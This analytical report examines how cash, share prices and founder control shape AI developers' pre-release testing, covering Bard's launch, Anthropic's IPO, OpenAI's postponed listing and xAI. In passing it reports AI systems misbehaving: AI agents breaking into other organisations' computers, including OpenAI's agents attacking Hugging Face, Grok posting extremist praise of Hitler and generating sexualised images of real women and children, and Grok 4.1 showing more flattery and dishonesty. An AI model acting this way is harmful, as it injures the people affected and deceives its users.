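Google's caution is more impressive than Anthropic's was in April, because Anthropic believed then that it was ahead. Mowshowitz considers Argon a large advance for Google but would not choose it over the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that is behind has more reason to hurry, but Google still limited access to Argon. Its large income must have made that easier, although Anthropic did something similar without a rich parent company.

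Google was much quicker with its smaller models. It released four versions of Gemini Flash, its cheaper line, in 106 days, the last two only three weeks apart. Smaller models are usually less dangerous, so they may need less testing, and teams can work on several at once. But companies can also afford to put them into free services with very many users. The pressure to ship may have moved to Flash, so Argon's slower schedule alone doesn't show that Google has become more patient.

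### Whether ample cash reduced the shortcuts

Cash seems to have let Google and Meta afford long delays. Google kept LaMDA from most of the public for well over a year and repeatedly postponed a flagship Gemini model in 2026, and Meta also delayed a model that year. An independent lab close to running out of money could not do this so easily. We don't know how much of the Gemini delay was for safety, because Google may have been unhappy with the model's performance.

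Money could not have prevented most of the shortcuts and failures at these companies. Google needed to publish a document on time, Microsoft needed to ask a board for approval, and Meta needed someone to delete a few paragraphs. None of these steps would have cost much or required a long delay. A company can have enough money for safety and still not give its safety staff the authority to stop a launch.

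There is only weak evidence that cash merely changes the kind of shortcut, from rushed tests at independent labs to poor documentation and harm to consumers at Big Tech. OpenAI has also had late system cards and complaints about harm to young users, and the Microsoft case involved a skipped review of a frontier model, which is neither a documentation problem nor an ordinary consumer harm. No Big Tech testers have publicly complained, as OpenAI's did, of having only days, but this may be because fewer people at Google and Meta have spoken out. Journalists wrote about the India test in February 2023, but Kokotajlo revealed only in 2024 that Microsoft had skipped the board's review. He could speak freely because he had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, a refusal that put shares worth about $1.7 million at risk.

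Ample cash probably reduces the pressure to rush a flagship model but does little to reduce the pressure to put AI into existing products. In their letter, the British lawmakers asked Google to publish the exact dates of its tests and name the outside bodies that took part. If every developer did the same, outsiders could check this by comparing how many days each one spent testing before release. They could see whether a Google model got more time than an OpenAI model of similar ability, and whether a Flash model in a free service got less time than a flagship that few people could use.

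## How share prices push listed technology companies to launch

Google, Meta and Microsoft can pay for AI without raising money from investors each year, but their share prices still change every trading day. Those prices depend on the profits investors expect over many years. If a rival demonstrates a better model, investors can lower their profit forecasts for a company even though its sales that week haven't changed.

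Executives care about a lower share price because they usually receive much of their pay in shares. They also have to explain themselves to financial analysts on quarterly calls. In early 2023, technology executives mentioned AI up to six times more often on these calls than in earlier quarters (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*).

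Launching a product is one of the few things managers can do within weeks that investors will notice. Campos Martins finds in *Measuring AI Driven Risk with Stock Prices* that sudden movements specific to AI companies' shares coincide with product launches, new versions, acquisitions and regulation. An extra month of testing gives investors no such news unless the company explains the delay.

The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold extra votes, which limits the pressure from share prices. Neither company is likely to replace its chief executive over a falling share price unless its founders agree.

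### How an event study works

Researchers use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. Since most shares rise and fall with the market, they first estimate what the share would have done on that day without the news. The rest of the movement is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = share's return − (alpha + beta × market's return)

Beta measures how much the share usually moves when the market moves. A share with a beta of 1.15 tends to fall 1.15 per cent when the market falls 1 per cent. Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market does not move, and is usually close to zero.

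On 8 February 2023, after an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard turned out to contain an error, Alphabet's shares closed 7.68 per cent lower, according to Zee Business' *How Bard’s goof up cost Google over $100 billion in market value* (2023). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.11 per cent that day, Kitco (2023) reports. An investment report from the University of Iowa (2023) gives Alphabet a beta of 1.15. With alpha set to zero, the calculation is:

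−7.68 − (0 + 1.15 × −1.11) = −6.40 per cent

The market therefore explains about 1.3 percentage points of the fall. ForkLog's *Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after a chatbot error* gives a closing price of $99.37. At that price, and with 12.81 billion shares, Alphabet lost about $106 billion in value. Roughly $88 billion of this was abnormal, meaning that the market's movement does not explain it.

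Share prices also move for no obvious reason, so researchers compare an abnormal return with the usual size of such movements. If Alphabet's unexplained daily movements were typically 2 per cent, a fall of 6.4 per cent would be more than three times that and unlikely to be chance.

A full study would estimate alpha and beta from trading before the event. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025), for example, uses 250 days of data, then adds up abnormal returns over windows of one, three and five days on either side of the event to get the cumulative abnormal return. A longer window includes the reactions of slower investors, but also more unrelated news.

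The estimate of Alphabet's abnormal loss also depends on the benchmark. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that bad news about one company can raise its rivals' shares, and so raise any industry index that includes them. Coulter and Bensinger report that Microsoft's shares rose around 3 per cent on the day Alphabet's fell. A benchmark made up mostly of Alphabet's rivals could therefore exaggerate that loss.

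Even a perfect benchmark could not show which news caused the fall, because the error came to light a day after Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, and just before Google gave a presentation that disappointed investors.

### The "code red" and the launch of Bard

Google began to hurry after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December its leaders declared a "code red", an internal alarm about the competition. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. These workers said Google's leaders became willing to take more risk and thought the public might forgive a flawed product if the company called it an "experiment".

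That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group that checked products against the company's AI principles. Google scored products in several categories on their readiness for release. Gennai told the group that child safety would still need a score of 100 per cent, but that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. In January the responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programmes, in company-wide layoffs.

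Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft's event. In Google's advertisement, Bard's answer wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. At its presentation on 8 February, Google gave no details of how or when it would add Bard to its main search engine.

Employees who tried Bard before its public release found more serious problems than a mistake about a telescope. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its advice on scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

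People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. On 21 March, Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain who had joined a waiting list, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Digital Education* (2023).

Gennai disputed the claim that the decision was hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. A Google spokesperson said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees also thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite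 ethical flaws* (2023) notes that the chatbots from OpenAI and Microsoft also stated falsehoods with great confidence.

If Bloomberg's sources are right that the reviewers thought Bard was not ready, Google overruled a risk review, no matter who made the final decision. The code red suggests that Google did so to save time. But the waiting list and the safeguards reduced the danger, and we can't tell how serious the remaining risks were without seeing the evaluation.

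### Whether the fall in Alphabet's shares caused the rush

The fall in the share price on 8 February cannot have started the rush to launch, because by then ChatGPT had been out for ten weeks and Google had declared its code red, relaxed its standard for fairness and announced Bard. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google had been "scrambling" for weeks, and that this had caused the rushed announcement and the embarrassing mistake. He thought the hurry led to the fall in the share price.

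An earlier fall in Alphabet's share price is not a good explanation either. In *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, Terada (2025) found that the release of ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on the share prices of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft. Google's managers seem to have recognised the threat before investors did. Alphabet's shares fell about 40 per cent in 2022, so managers may already have felt some pressure from investors, but ChatGPT was available only for the last month of that year.

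However, the fall came before Google decided in March to launch Bard despite the risk evaluation, and it may have convinced the company's leaders that further delay would be expensive. None of the workers in Bloomberg's account gave the share price as a reason, but few of them would have heard senior leaders discuss it.

The fall in the share price may also have made Google more careful. Google said the error showed the importance of "a rigorous testing process" and that it was starting a programme with outside testers that week. Nearly six weeks passed between the fall and the launch, but Google may have planned the programme anyway, so we cannot attribute that interval to the fall.

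One Google employee wrote that "pushing Bard to market in a panic validated the market's fear about us", according to Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2023). The University of Iowa's report lists Alphabet's shares at $108.87 in mid-April, slightly above their price before the fall. The loss that made a quick launch look attractive lasted only about two months, though Google could not have known this in February.

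### How investors respond to releases

Outside AI, investors seem to reward launches and penalise companies whose rivals launch first. The Mack Institute's *Product Innovation, Market Sentiment, and Resource Allocation* covers nearly 19,000 product versions from 180 listed companies. In its initial findings, a company's shares drifted upwards for about 30 days after a launch, while its competitors' cumulative returns fell sharply. Managers therefore have reason to answer a rival's launch quickly, both to stop their own share price falling and to benefit from the rise that follows a launch.

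The evidence on AI is more limited. Terada found that Microsoft's shares did not react significantly when it invested billions in OpenAI, but rose when it added OpenAI's technology to Bing and its Edge browser. Apple's shares also rose when it added the technology to the iPhone's operating system. Investors seem to have cared more about products that people could use than about spending on research. When Microsoft's shares rose on the Bing launch, investors did not know that OpenAI had warned the company about the early Bing model's answers.

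*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses records of AI use between January 2024 and April 2026 to measure companies' exposure to AI, meaning how much their shares rise when people use more of it. Around releases by frontier developers, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7 per cent over five days. After adjusting for other common influences on share prices, the difference was 0.9 per cent, with weaker statistical support. Releases by other developers had less effect. This shows that investors revalue many companies when a frontier model appears, but not that the company releasing the model gains.

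Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026) reports an average cumulative abnormal return of 2.4 per cent for Google's shares across 64 records its models set on AI tests. The figure is unreliable. The paper also lists four Microsoft events with no variation in their returns, which suggests that it counted one day four times. If a single Google model set records on several tests at once, the 64 records could represent far fewer launches. Despite its own figures, the paper concludes that markets don't react to such records.

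Developers now release models so often that several releases may fall within one event window. A simple comparison of prices before and after a Google launch could easily pick up the response to an OpenAI launch two days later. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) therefore estimates the effects of all the releases together, so that one day's return can reflect more than one of them.

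FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk* reports that investors increasingly see AI as a threat to existing businesses, citing a study by the consultancy Prometeia of 13 events between May 2025 and February 2026. This shift could add to the pressure on a large technology company to launch, because a launch can reassure shareholders that AI will not damage its business.

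### How investors respond to failures

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (*Finance Research Letters*, 2024) reports the largest estimated loss from AI incidents, an average cumulative abnormal loss of 21.04 per cent. But the estimate covers only five American companies, and one or two that were in trouble for other reasons could account for much of the average. The rest of the industry lost only 0.13 per cent over three days.

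In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compare 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to their shareholders. They note that most incidents are too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet. They also cite Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an incident when the company has already disclosed that kind of risk. A warning in an annual report may therefore protect the share price without making the product any safer.

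Nobody seems to have published an event study of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed that summer, so they had no daily share price to reflect investors' response to their incidents.

Bard is still the clearest case of investors punishing a frontier developer for a visible failure, but they were not reacting to the failure alone. Other chatbots made similar errors, but Alphabet's came when investors already feared that it was falling behind. Coulter and Bensinger attribute the $88 billion loss to both the mistake and an unimpressive presentation. Managers could therefore conclude from the loss that they should check a product more carefully or that they should launch it sooner. On the present evidence, investors reward products that reach customers and punish failures that make a company look weak against its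 rivals.

### When the share price favours testing

A company that expects to lose $88 billion over one wrong sentence has a strong reason to test its model before launch. Suppose that waiting a month to test a model would lower a company's share price by 1 per cent, and that a visible failure would lower it by 6.4 per cent, as on 8 February. Shareholders would gain from the delay if testing reduced the chance of a failure by more than about 16 percentage points, for example from 30 per cent to 10 per cent.

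Now suppose the danger is a disaster that would wipe out the company, and a month of tests would cut its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The tests would save shareholders only 0.09 per cent of the company's value on average, so shareholders would still lose by waiting. This is true even if investors know the probabilities exactly, because the share price doesn't include the harm to everyone else.

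Investors can see a launch date, but they usually cannot see how well a company tested the model. They may therefore value a careless company as highly as a careful one until the careless one has an accident. Harm that takes years to appear has even less effect, especially on executives who expect to have sold their shares by then.

Share prices can sometimes reflect danger in advance. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied American companies outside the technology industry after the release of ChatGPT. They used each company's environmental, social and governance ratings from before the release as a measure of how well it managed risk. In the two weeks after the release, shares in companies with low ratings did about 4 percentage points worse than shares in companies with high ratings. The difference was largest among companies with high exposure to AI,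 and ratings for data privacy and security mattered most. The price of insurance against a severe fall in the shares also rose more for the poorly rated companies, while analysts' profit forecasts for the two groups did not diverge. This suggests that investors were worried about rare disasters rather than ordinary losses.

In that case, investors could rely on ratings. Detailed system cards and outside test results could serve the same purpose for frontier developers, but only if they appeared before release and investors could compare them. Even then, the effect might not last. Ceccarelli and Wang calculate that buying the poorly rated companies with high AI exposure, and betting against the well-rated ones, would have earned around 55 per cent over 2023 and 2024. They interpret this as a reward for bearing risk. A manager who looked only at the share price in those two years would have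 seen little reason to become more careful.

Investors also have little reason to worry about harm to people who cannot make the company pay. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. Some of those societal harms may have cost the companies money that they did not disclose, but the researchers think it more likely that the harms cost them little.

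They suggest that public authorities could use fines to turn such harms into financial risks. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned uses of AI. Based on Alphabet's 2022 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $20 billion, less than a quarter of its abnormal loss on 8 February 2023. But Alphabet's shares recovered within about two months, while a fine would permanently reduce its cash.

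## What changes when an independent lab sells shares to the public

Anthropic has had a daily share price since 19 November 2026, when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange in an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share. The shares reached $115 on the first day and closed at $97.17, according to Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha in *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading*. They first closed below $83 on 24 November. The next day they fell as low as $73.85 before closing at $82.79, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026).

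### How much Anthropic raised

Reports of the total differ because they count different sales. The banks that ran the main offering used their option to buy 147 million extra shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to technology companies. The table adds up all three sales, using the share numbers in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026).

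| What the total includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| New shares Anthropic sold in the main offering (956 million) | $79.4 billion |
| Main offering, with 24 million shares from existing shareholders | $81.3 billion |
| Main offering and extra shares | $93.5 billion |
| Main offering and private sale | $107.3 billion |
| All three sales | $119.5 billion |
| All three sales, without the existing shareholders' part | $117.6 billion |

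The last figure is the total that went to Anthropic itself. Subtracting about $550 million in bank fees leaves the $117 billion that Zinner reports.

### A daily price instead of funding rounds

A listed lab can sell more shares at the market price whenever it likes, while a private lab has to persuade a few large investors to agree on a price at each funding round and could run short of money if a round fails. Anthropic was in no danger of running out of money before it listed. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*. The share sales brought this to about $249 billion. In the testing calculation, a delay cost Anthropic at most about $400 million a week in lost growth, so a four-week delay would use up less than 1 per cent of its cash.

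But Anthropic may need investors again. Mascarenhas and colleagues report that analysts at Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that ran the sale, expect the company to spend more cash than it brings in each year until 2030. To raise another $20 billion, Anthropic would have to sell 241 million shares at $83, or 271 million at the low of $73.85.

The listing also changes who loses when a delay lowers the share price. If bad news had cut the offer price by 1 per cent, Anthropic would have received about $1.2 billion less for the same shares. A 1 per cent fall after the sale takes no cash from the company but lowers the value of the staff's shares by about $2.3 billion.

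Listed companies in the United States also publish results every quarter, and investors compare those results with analysts' forecasts. Goldman's analysts expect Anthropic's revenue to reach roughly $685 billion in 2030, more than eight times its run rate at the end of October, and a slow year would make that forecast hard to meet.

Quarterly results also make the timing of a delay matter. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October. If it kept rising by $10 billion a month, revenue over the next three months would be about $24 billion. If all the growth came from new models and a delay stopped it for the first month, Anthropic would lose about $2.1 billion of that revenue, or 9 per cent. If the delay stopped growth for the third month instead, Anthropic would lose only $0.4 billion that quarter, but about $2.5 billion in the next. Managers who care about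 the current quarter therefore have most reason to hurry a launch planned for its start. They can reduce the damage from a delay by warning analysts early.

### Losses and fixed bills

Anthropic's reported loss for 2025 greatly overstates how short of money it was. The net loss of $42 billion included an accounting charge of roughly $34 billion, mainly from the rising value of financing that could convert into shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The business itself lost about $8 billion.

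The effect was even larger in 2026, when such revaluations accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half. The operating loss for the first nine months was only about $1.3 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share*. Anthropic would have made an operating profit in the third quarter without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching charitable donations.

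The company's computing bills are a more serious source of pressure. IBTimes UK puts fixed or minimum payments at $265.6 billion or more through June 2030. Spread evenly over four years, that is about $1.3 billion a week, as much as Anthropic's revenue for the whole third quarter. Anthropic was still private when it signed its roughly $900 billion of commitments, which run to 2045, so the listing did not create this pressure, and the new money makes the next few years of bills easier to pay.

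### What Anthropic told investors about holding models back

Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its 335-page prospectus to risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Yeni Safak reports that Anthropic warned in this section that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious rivals.

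Anthropic also warned of the opposite mistake, in which it discovers a dangerous ability only after release and has to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Its use of AI in its own research could make models improve faster than the company can develop safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

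The company was less clear about what caution is worth to shareholders. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that in a draft of the prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain, but said it believed the market would reward safe systems. The draft did not give the amount Anthropic spends on safety research, so outsiders cannot use the accounts to check whether that spending falls when sales disappoint. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

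The length of the risk section is weak evidence of either danger or candour. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. One reason is that a warning makes it harder for investors to sue.

### Lawsuits over disclosure

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement or left out an important fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Their damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offer price, so a suit against Anthropic had little value while its shares stayed above the $83 offer price. With 1.127 billion shares sold to the public, each dollar below $83 adds as much as $1.1 billion to what buyers could claim. Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that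 something other than the misstatement or omission caused the fall, such as a general decline in AI shares.

Securities law gives a listed lab a reason to tell investors about alarming test results. Warning that a problem could occur may not be enough if it already has. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors pursue a case against Alphabet, which had described security problems as a possibility when it allegedly already knew of a flaw in its Google+ social network.

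The threat of lawsuits could also make system cards less useful, because investors' lawyers can quote any optimistic sentence in them after an accident. A company might respond by publishing less or by filling the cards with standard warnings. Shareholders can sue only over their own losses, so if a model harms other people without affecting the share price, securities law gives the company no extra reason to be careful.

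### Staff shares and sale dates

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an average of about $44 million each, though some hold far more than others. A 1 per cent fall in the share price reduces the value of the average holding by about $440,000. Employees owned valuable shares before the listing, but now they can see the price every day and sell some of their shares.

Existing shareholders cannot sell all their shares at once, because a lock-up agreement bans sales for a set period. Employees could sell 10 per cent on the first day. On 15 December 2026, up to 303 million more shares become available for sale, worth about $25 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic Aktie* lists three further dates in January and February, when about a billion more become available. Up to 1.7 billion follow two trading days after the 2026 results, and roughly 3 billion after the next quarter's results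 or on 17 May 2027, whichever comes first. The founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year, although Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering itself, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*.

Some of the largest blocks of employee shares become available to sell after financial results, so employees gain most if those results are good and no safety problem comes to light just before them. A tester who delays a model in the weeks before results could cost colleagues a lot of money.

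Anthropic has limited this incentive. After the first financial results, most employees can sell only through plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. These employees cannot respond to a worrying test result by selling immediately, but they still want the share price to be high on the planned date.

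Selling shares can also make employees more independent. Someone who has already turned a few million dollars of shares into cash has less to lose financially by objecting to a launch or resigning over it. But Kreps, the Cornell professor, told NPR that the new wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

### Amodei's promise and the experts' doubts

Dario Amodei argued that going public would help Anthropic keep its promise not to bend to business or political pressure by strengthening its finances. Legal experts told NPR that the demands on a public company could interfere with decisions such as whether to delay a risky model, and Tallarita expects investors to press the company over such decisions.

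Anthropic's public shareholders will have little power over the company. Each ordinary share carries one vote, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, but the founders can outvote everyone else. Unhappy shareholders therefore cannot replace the founders' chosen directors or force a sale of the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) slightly overstates this when it says public shareholders will have "zero voice" in running the company.

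Public shareholders can still sell their shares. If enough of them do, the share price falls, employees become poorer, and Anthropic has to give recruits more shares to offer them the same pay. Tallarita's warning is therefore more convincing if the pressure comes through employees rather than shareholder votes. Amodei's argument is strongest for the next year or two, while the company has plenty of cash. It does not address the concern about employees' wealth, which depends on the share price however much cash the company holds.

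### Whether a safety decision has moved the share price

No safety decision by Anthropic has yet measurably moved its share price. In the first five trading days, analysts blamed the price movements on a wider fall in technology shares, doubts about spending on AI, and Anthropic's high valuation. The chipmaker Nvidia had lost its chief executive shortly before the listing, and Apple said it was developing a rival AI agent. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that investors also feared heavy sales by employees.

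General market movements cannot fully explain Anthropic's share price. Dina notes that the shares missed a rally in AI stocks on 23 November, after Nvidia brought back its chief executive. But this could have happened because investors feared that employees would sell their shares, or because the offer price was too high, even if investors' view of safety had not changed.

Researchers would struggle to detect any share-price reaction to a safety decision. They usually need months of earlier prices to calculate an abnormal return, and Anthropic will not have 250 trading days of prices until about November 2027. They could use similar companies' shares as a guide, but Anthropic's price has been moving too much for a small effect to stand out. If its unexplained daily movements are typically 5 per cent, a safety decision would have to move the price by about 10 per cent, or $150 billion in market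 value, to be clearly visible.

Before Anthropic listed, AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called for slower development in September and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to Dagens PS. Investors may have feared that the whole industry would slow down and buy fewer chips. If so, the fall doesn't show how they would treat one developer that delayed a model while its rivals carried on.

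### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, the same month as Anthropic. On 11 September, Altman said safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. He was happy to do the safety work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

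This is unusual evidence, from the head of a frontier lab, that a listing could make safety decisions harder. But Altman also had an interest in giving a responsible reason for a delay that investors might otherwise see as weakness. Safety cannot fully explain the timing either. According to Ma, the New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027, mainly because SpaceX's shares had fallen after its listing. That report came before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI website Hugging Face in July, one of the incidents behind the safety fears in September.

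Investor nervousness fits the June date better. The Korea Times reports that many other companies also moved their listings to 2027, and Yeni Safak reports that OpenAI wanted to see how investors received Anthropic. Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range, so the weak market did not force every company to wait.

OpenAI's losses would have made it harder to impress investors. In the third quarter it lost $1.09 on operations for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost about three cents. Altman spoke before that quarter ended, but he would have known roughly how much the company was spending. Sales growth was less of a problem at that point. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate rose 20 per cent between June and July.

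The $122 billion OpenAI raised in March allowed it to delay listing, but doesn't explain why it wanted to. Amazon owes OpenAI $35 billion only once OpenAI lists or achieves AGI, so Altman was giving up some money by waiting, at least for a time, though a poor listing might have cost OpenAI more.

Market conditions and large losses would probably have been enough to delay OpenAI's listing even without any safety concern. The safety explanation would be more convincing if markets recovered, OpenAI's losses shrank and the company still waited until it had finished specific safety work. Staying private also leaves OpenAI dependent on funding rounds, and it was trying to raise $30 billion within weeks of Altman's interview.

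## Developers funded or controlled by one wealthy founder

A founder with enough money can run an AI developer at a loss for years and postpone a model without anyone else's approval, but can also release a model that every tester in the company considers dangerous. The head of an independent lab or a Big Tech division usually has to satisfy investors, a board or a parent company, who may push for speed but may also object to recklessness. A founder who holds most of the votes can ignore both the pressure and the objections.

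The testing calculation shows how much then depends on one person's beliefs. Suppose delay costs a founder $50 million a week instead of the $200 million in the first example, because no funding round depends on the launch. The best testing time rises from ten weeks to nearly 16. But the expected loss is now the founder's own estimate, and a founder who puts it at $200 million instead of $10 billion would do no testing.

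### Who paid for xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and has controlled it since, but he was its main source of money for less than a year. An asterisk in the table again marks an entry based on general knowledge.

| Period | Main sources of money | Founder-funded? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Musk, until xAI sought up to $1 billion from investors in December* | Largely |
| 2024 | Outside investors, in two rounds of $6 billion* | No |
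| 2025 to January 2026 | Outside investors and lenders; $2 billion each from SpaceX and Tesla*; the social network X's sales, after xAI bought it in March 2025* | No, though Musk ran the companies that contributed |
| February to June 2026 | SpaceX | No |
| Since 12 June 2026 | SpaceX, including its new public shareholders and Anthropic's rent | No |

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 by issuing new shares. The deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web (2026). Musk controlled both companies, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) accounts for the purchase as a deal between businesses under common control.

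By then xAI needed a parent company that could cover its losses. SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) puts SpaceX's total net loss for 2025 at $4.9 billion, so the company would probably have made a profit without AI. Axios also reports that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Three months of those payments would more than cover the AI segment's first-quarter loss, before subtracting the cost of running the computers.

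SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026. It raised $75 billion by selling 555.6 million shares at $135 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026). The shares closed the first day at $160.95, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Much of that money was not available for new AI work. Fortune (2026) calculated before the sale that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of it, partly to repay debt held by xAI's investors.

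Since the merger, xAI has been funded much like a Big Tech division but controlled differently. Musk kept 82.4 per cent of SpaceX's votes after the listing, and nobody can remove him against his will. His majority also exempts the company from Nasdaq's requirement that most directors be independent. To sue directors on SpaceX's behalf, a shareholder must hold 3 per cent of the shares, worth about $63 billion at the first day's closing price. At Anthropic, a shareholder with $2 million of shares can sue over how directors balance profit and the public interest. xAI began as a Nevada public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing the change.

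Musk still has money at stake. He holds 5.22 billion SpaceX shares, according to SiliconANGLE, so a 1 per cent fall from the first day's closing price would reduce their value by about $8 billion. But investors also value SpaceX for its rockets and satellites, so a problem with an AI model might barely move the share price.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers users publicly on X, posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Days earlier xAI had added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if the evidence supported them. The company deleted posts and removed the instruction. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. On 12 July xAI apologised for the bot's "horrific behavior" and blamed a code change, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts.

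xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, a day after the worst of the posts and without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, both competitors, criticised the omission in public. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. It published the results only on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, whereas Google had taken about three weeks to publish its late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the same day xAI published its finished safety framework, more than three months after its own deadline.

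A shortage of money is a poor explanation for the hurry, because xAI had raised $10 billion in loans and share sales at the start of July. Within a week of the scandal, the US Defense Department still announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same limit as Anthropic's contract.

Documentation improved after that. xAI published a model card for Grok 4.1 when it launched the model in November 2025. According to the card, Grok 4.1 was more prone to flattery and dishonesty than Grok 4. xAI disclosed the problem but had not fixed it before release.

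### The sexualised images of early 2026

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok produced more than a million sexualised images, including some of real women and children, according to Liberal.gr's *xAI*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch and The Verge. On 9 January X limited the image tool on its platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

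Governments reacted faster than they usually do to AI products:

- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and lifted the blocks after X had added safeguards.
- Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January.
- Ireland's data protection authority began an inquiry in February into Grok's use of personal data, including children's.
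- New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. The state claims that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that the companies ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), published on 1 December.

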